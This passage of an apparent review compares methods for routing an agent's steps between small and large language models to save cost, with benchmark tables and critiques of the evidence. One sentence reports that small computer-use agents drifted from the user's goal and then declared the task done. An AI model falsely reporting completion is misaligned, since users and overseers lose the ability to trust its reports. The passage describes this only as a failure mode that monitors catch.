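STEER works on mathematics but loses 5 to 9 points on planning, puzzles and questions that need several linked facts, where it is only 1 or 2 points better than random choice. Its most striking result is 20% higher accuracy on AIME with 48% less computation, but the accuracy gain comes from 12 right answers out of 120 instead of 10. Each threshold was also chosen by its test results, which inflates the scores of all the methods compared.

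Si, Lee and Bastani (2026), in *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning*, trained a tiny network to decide when to switch models, using STEER's score and simple facts such as the length of the step. On school mathematics, their method scored 94.5% with 54% less computation than the large model, which scored 94.6%. STEER scored 94.4% with 40% less computation. On the two harder sets, the paper's figures for STEER are identical to those in the original STEER paper, so they don't count as a second test.

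### How TwinRouterBench labels an agent's steps

An agent's steps are harder to grade than steps in a proof. A search that misses the right file looks like a perfectly good search, and the damage appears several steps later. Yang and colleagues therefore grade a step in TwinRouterBench by whether the whole task still succeeds after a cheaper model takes that step. They sorted 11 models into four price tiers and labelled each step with the cheapest tier that was good enough:

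1. A top-tier model completes the task. The researchers drop tasks that it fails.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 guesses which steps a cheaper model could handle and the lowest tier worth trying for each.
3. A model from that tier takes the first such step, and a top-tier model takes all the later ones.
4. If the task still passes with no more model calls than before, the cheaper model keeps the step. Otherwise the researchers try the next tier up, and if every cheaper tier fails, the step stays in the top tier.
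5. The process moves on to the next step and leaves the earlier replacements in place.

Because of the last rule, each later step receives the cheap models' real outputs, and the final combination of models has completed the task together at least once. The procedure also needs far fewer tests than trying every combination. For a task with nine steps and four tiers, it tests at most 27 pairs of step and tier, while there are 262,144 possible combinations.

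The labels have three weaknesses. First, steps that Opus ruled out keep the top-tier label untested. Second, a tier counts as good enough if any of its models passes, with up to three tries, but a router still has to choose the right model within the tier. In a check on final steps, this rule recovered 28 of 33 possible downgrades, compared with 15 when the researchers tried one model. Third, a single success can be luck. When the researchers repeated one step from each of the five kinds of task three times, the coding step passed every time and the other four each failed once.

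| Kind of task | Steps | Cheapest tier is enough | Top tier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 248 | 96% | 0% |
| Questions about documents | 193 | 95% | 1% |
| Meeting summaries | 145 | 91% | 0% |
| General agent tasks | 48 | 85% | 2% |
| Software repair | 336 | 28% | 50% |

Only 18% of the 970 steps need the top tier. Nearly all of those come from software repair, so the average mostly reflects the mix of tasks.

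### A top model as the router

Asking a strong model to choose a tier for each step worked badly in one test on coding tasks. Yang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a description of the 11 models, including their scores on software repair, and had it name a tier for each step. Of the 147 coding steps that needed the top tier and got a valid answer, it sent only 7 there and sent 34 to the cheapest tier. All 40 coding tasks had at least one step assigned to too weak a model, so the benchmark counts all 40 as failures.

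This test used one prompt, and Opus had to answer with a single token, so it could not reason first. The 40 failures were also calculated, because nobody ran the tasks with the models Opus chose. The calculation assumes that a task fails if even one step goes to a model weaker than its label, which is too strict. By the same method, a rule-based router called UncommonRoute fails 39 of the 40 tasks, but in live runs on other tasks it solved 73 of 100. Agents evidently recover from many weak steps, although the live router also spent heavily on strong models.

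### The hundred coding tasks

The live test used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with official tests to check each fix. At each call the router chose among four models, from DeepSeek V3.2 up to Opus 4.6. The costs are the amounts actually billed, so they include the expense of switching between prompt caches.

| System | Tasks solved | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|
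| Opus 4.6 for every step | 74 | $54.73 |
| UncommonRoute, trained on the step labels | 75 | $25.66 |
| SR-KNN, a router that compares requests with stored examples | 75 | $55.61 |
| UncommonRoute, rule-based | 73 | $172.56 |

The trained router, a simple statistical classifier, cut the bill by 53%. It uses an embedding of the latest request and facts such as the number of messages so far. The rule-based version cost more than three times as much as using Opus throughout, and repeated switching between models is a likely cause. SR-KNN saved nothing, so routing by step does not by itself save money.

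The sample is too small to show that the trained router is as good as Opus. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 11 points worse to 13 points better. Both systems attempted the same tasks, which should narrow the interval, but it is still quite possible that the router is several points worse.

The tasks were also not chosen at random. They are 82 bugs from Django, a web framework, and 18 from Astropy, an astronomy library. The researchers took the tasks that two earlier sets of results had in common, removed 19 that were among the labelled training tasks, and kept the first 100 of the remaining 101 in alphabetical order. The common tasks all came from Django and Astropy, so at least 19 of the 40 labelled coding tasks did too. The router may have learned what bugs in these two projects look like, and it could do worse on unfamiliar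 code.

Commonstack AI, which publishes the benchmark's code and data, also makes UncommonRoute, the router that won. The tasks and scoring code are public, so others can repeat the test. Until someone does, the 53% is promising, but it comes from a company with an interest in the result.

### How many steps need the top model

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *AgentRouter*, write that 55% to 70% of steps in the business agent systems they have run do not need a top-tier model, but they give no data for those systems. In their benchmark of 2,400 tasks, the share was higher, at 86%.

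Their router assigns each step to a model based on the type of step, how much reasoning it seems to need, how many tools it uses, the required output format and how much text has accumulated. They trained it on 50,000 steps, each labelled with the cheapest tier whose quality came within 2% of the top tier's. Like Yang and colleagues, they ran earlier steps on their cheap models before labelling the next one. The router cut costs by 72% and kept 97.3% of the top model's quality.

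These savings probably don't carry over to long coding tasks. The benchmark's tasks had only 4 to 12 steps, and the router is designed for a sequence of steps known in advance. The top model was GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. The system used the correct answers to find finished tasks that scored too low, then reran their failed steps with GPT-4o. Fewer than 4% of tasks needed this, but a live system would have to rely on a fallible judge to find them. Even in this benchmark, 26% of coding steps needed the top model, compared with 9% for document analysis. Yang and colleagues' 50% for software repair, with harder tasks and stronger top models, fits the same pattern.

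Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, also objects that AgentRouter's prices cover only the tokens that models write, while in a long agent run the model mostly rereads the run's history. In 600 recorded coding runs, a typical run took 60 to 134 calls, depending on the model and the agent software, and 98.6% of the input could come from the prompt cache. The number of calls explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale). A small model that takes twice as many calls to do the same work can therefore lose much of its price advantage.

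Kumar also tested using the small model without giving it the whole conversation. When a tool returns a long output, such as a build log, the small model reads it and adds a short summary to the large model's conversation. This keeps the large model's cache intact and leaves it less to reread on every later call. The summary saves money if the number of remaining calls exceeds the small model's input price divided by the large model's price for cached text. If the large model costs 4 times as much per token and reads cached text at a tenth of its input price, this ratio is 2.5, so three more calls are enough.

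The typical tool output in these runs was 118 to 286 tokens, which leaves little to summarise. Fable 5.2's cache reads cost $0.20 per million tokens, so removing 286 tokens from each of 50 later calls saves about 0.3 cents. Kumar found that handing outputs to a cheaper model raised costs in half of the settings tested. Summarising with a smaller model makes most sense for the rare output of many thousands of tokens.

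### Escalating when the agent is stuck or drifting

A system can also let the small model act by default and monitor it for signs of trouble. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In its analysis of small models, failed runs were typically much longer than successful ones (2.8 times as long for EvoCUA-8B) and contained more repeated actions. In other failed runs, the agent drifted from what the user wanted while every action looked reasonable, then declared the task done.

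The cascade has two monitors, one for each problem. Both are small text classifiers that run after every step and read the agent's recent reasoning and actions.

The stuck monitor checks for loops and lack of progress. If its score is above a threshold, the large model takes the next step, with the small model's recent history as context. The milestone monitor checks for points at which the agent seems to have finished a meaningful part of the task. At each of these points, a large model compares the current screen with the one saved at the previous milestone and checks whether the agent is still on track to meet the user's goal. The small model continues if it is; otherwise the large model takes over.

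The table gives results on OSWorld, a set of about 360 desktop tasks.

| System | Success | Cost per task | Steps by the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B alone | 43.3% | $0.022 | 0% |
| EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | $0.051 | 41% |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 60.1% | $0.132 | 100% |
| EvoCUA-8B with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.4% | $0.224 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 58.1% | $0.881 | 100% |

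The cascade with Kimi cost 61% less than Kimi alone and solved about 7 fewer tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cascade with Claude had the largest reported saving, about 75%. But Kimi alone was cheaper and solved more tasks, so a team that could use Kimi would have no reason to build the Claude cascade. Savings were smaller on web tasks, where the best cascade with GPT-5.2 cost 38% less than GPT-5.2 alone and scored 58.8%, compared with 60.1%. GPT-5.2 took 56% of the steps in that cascade.

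Each monitor improved results on its own, and the two together worked best. Checking at fixed intervals of 3, 5 or 7 steps was worse. On web tasks, the best fixed interval scored 52.5% and cost more than the monitors. These tasks last only about ten steps, so a fixed check often comes too early or too late.

The stuck monitor is more reliable. It matched a large model's labels with an F1 of 91.5%, while the milestone monitor reached only 62%. About 4 in 10 of the milestones it flagged were false, and it missed about a third of the real ones. This is partly because milestones are vague. When GPT-5.2 labelled the same data twice, its two sets of labels matched with an F1 of only 77%. A false milestone triggers one unneeded check, but a missed one can leave the agent drifting until the end.

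### Letting the small model ask for help

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeWise*, ran a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the user's own machine and let it hand single steps to GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. They first chose the steps at random. When GPT-5.5 took 40% of them, results varied widely, and some runs did as well as GPT-5.5 alone. Some of that variation must be due to chance.

To find out whether the choice of steps mattered, the researchers sorted the steps of 2,400 runs by type and compared runs of the same task with the same budget. Runs were more likely to succeed when the large model did more of the writing and editing of code (correlation 0.20, 95% interval 0.10 to 0.30). The correlation was weaker for reading and searching, and indistinguishable from zero for the other types of step. Even the correlation for writing and editing code is small, so the type of step explains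 only a little of what makes a run succeed.

The small model is bad at deciding when to ask the larger one for help. On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 alone solved 74%. GPT-5.5 and the untrained Qwen model together solved 51% when Qwen decided when to hand over a step, and 72% when the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini decided. Showing GPT-5.4-mini the small model's analysis of the next step made the results worse, probably because a mistaken analysis hides the need for help.

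The researchers then trained the small model to decide for itself when to ask the large model for help. Each run earned a reward for success and a bonus that shrank with each call to the large model. A critic model also marked each decision about whether to ask. Without the critic's marks, the small model asked for help 9.0 times per task and solved 65% of tasks. With them, it asked 5.8 times and solved 72%, and the share of its requests that concerned writing or editing code rose from 29% to 43%.

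The table shows the share of tasks solved in one attempt and the total bill for the large model. SWE-ReBench is a set of 110 software repair tasks.

| System | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-ReBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 74.2%, $90 | 56.4%, $201 |
| Random handovers | 66.3%, $74 | 50.0%, $138 |
| STEER | 66.3%, $62 | 48.2%, $126 |
| EdgeWise, trained to ask | 71.9%, $57 | 58.2%, $98 |

EdgeWise solved two fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 on the first set and two more on the second, so they performed about equally well. With Opus 4.8 as its large model, EdgeWise solved three fewer tasks than Opus 4.8 alone on each set and cost 34% to 63% less. STEER, which had worked on mathematics, did no better on these tasks than handing over at random, though it cost somewhat less. The small model's confidence in its words seems to be a poor guide to whether a command is a good idea.

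The bills leave out computing done on the user's machine. The researchers describe them as based on input and output prices, without mentioning a discount for cached text. If GPT-5.5 alone would have read most of its history from a cache, the real saving is smaller than the reported 37% to 51%.

### Letting the small model try the whole task

A simpler design checks the small model's work only after its attempt ends. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) tests this on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion parameters, works on each bug under a time limit. If its repair passes the tests, the task is finished. If it runs out of time or its repair fails, GLM-4.7, with 355 billion parameters, starts again from the original code.

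The small model was good at easy repairs and nearly useless at hard ones:

| Time an experienced engineer would need | Tasks | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 62% | 77% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 261 | 36% | 68% |
| Over an hour | 45 | 2% | 36% |

On the 466 tasks with complete records for both models, the cascade used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours (running time multiplied by the number of chips) than the large model alone. It solved 73.4% of the tasks, compared with 71.2% for the large model. The cascade reduced GPU-hours by 33.5% on the easy tasks but only about 8.5% on the others, where the small model often worked for a long time and failed. The average task took 84.5 minutes with the cascade and 41.6 with the large model alone, so the design suits work that someone hands over and reviews later.

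The researchers also simulated a router that knew how hard each task was. It saved 17.9%, and they conclude that a time limit is nearly as good as perfect knowledge of difficulty. But this router sent all the easy and medium tasks, 92% of the total, to the small model first, just as the cascade did. The two systems differed only on the 38 hard tasks, so they could hardly have given different results. A router that knew which tasks the small model would solve could have saved much more.

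The time limit itself contributed little. The best limit was 120 minutes, already the maximum for any run in the experiment, and shorter limits saved less. In the best setting, tasks went to the large model mainly because of the tests.

Those were the benchmark's own tests, written to check the correct repair, and a developer with a new bug doesn't have them. The developer can see that a repair is empty or breaks the existing tests, but a repair that leaves the bug in place may pass both checks. Based on the published success rates, the small model solved about 204 of the 466 tasks, and the large model then solved about 138 of the rest. The cascade solved only 10 more tasks than the large model alone. That lead would disappear if the developer's check accepted more than about 7% of the small model's wrong repairs, and at 30% the cascade's success rate would fall to about 65%.

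The comparison also favours the cascade because it gets two attempts at each task, with the answer key used to check the first, while the large model gets only one. The researchers ran each model once on each task and combined the records afterwards instead of running the cascade itself, so the results leave out run-to-run variation. They avoided the most accurate small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, because it took so many more steps that it cost more.

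*SWE-Router* (2026) proposes a middle course. It argues that a coding task's description is a poor guide to whether the cheaper model will succeed, so the router should read the first part of the attempt before deciding. According to Kumar, the cheaper model explores for a set number of calls before the router decides. This could stop many of the long failures that wiped out most of the timeout cascade's savings, but the large model would have to either read the work so far, which adds cost, or start from nothing.

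### Which steps a small model can take over

Yang and colleagues sorted all their labelled steps by what the model was doing.

| What the step does | Steps | Cheapest tier is enough | Top tier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a tool or function | 254 | 95% | 0% |
| Summarises or answers | 359 | 92% | 1% |
| Edits code | 88 | 44% | 44% |
| Searches for files | 85 | 39% | 40% |
| Reads a known source | 55 | 31% | 44% |
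| Tests or debugs | 129 | 21% | 55% |

Small models have been able to stand in for larger ones on well-specified function calls and on answering from supplied documents. The evidence for both comes mostly from short tasks, though. Almost all the function calls come from one test in which the typical task has a single step, so the table doesn't show that a small model can safely make the fortieth call of a long run.

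Debugging is the kind of step where a small model is least able to replace a large one, and about half of the other coding steps need a model above the two cheapest tiers. Even among searching and reading steps, which look easy, 40% to 44% needed the top tier, possibly because finding the right file can depend on understanding the bug. This conflicts with the finding by Shi and colleagues that the large model's help mattered most for writing and editing code and only slightly for reading. The two studies used different agents, models and measures, so a coding team would have to test on its own tasks whether a small model can do the searching and reading.

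A small model can do some of an agent's routine clicking and typing, but only if a monitor can hand the work to the larger model when the small one goes wrong. In Wei and colleagues' desktop tests, which used such a monitor, the small model took 37% to 61% of the steps, depending on the pair of models.

None of these tests shows that a small model can be trusted with an action that nobody can undo, because a benchmark restarts after each failure and a shop can't take back a message to a customer. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), a mathematical study of which model size uses the fewest resources, finds that a strict limit on the chance of failure can rule out every model, large or small. In its example with tools, this happened once tasks had more than about nine steps. The study recommends changing the task, for instance by having a person confirm the irreversible step. In the shop example,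 the small model could find the order, fill in the number of days since purchase and draft the reply, while the software checks the deadline and an employee approves any large credit before the agent issues it.
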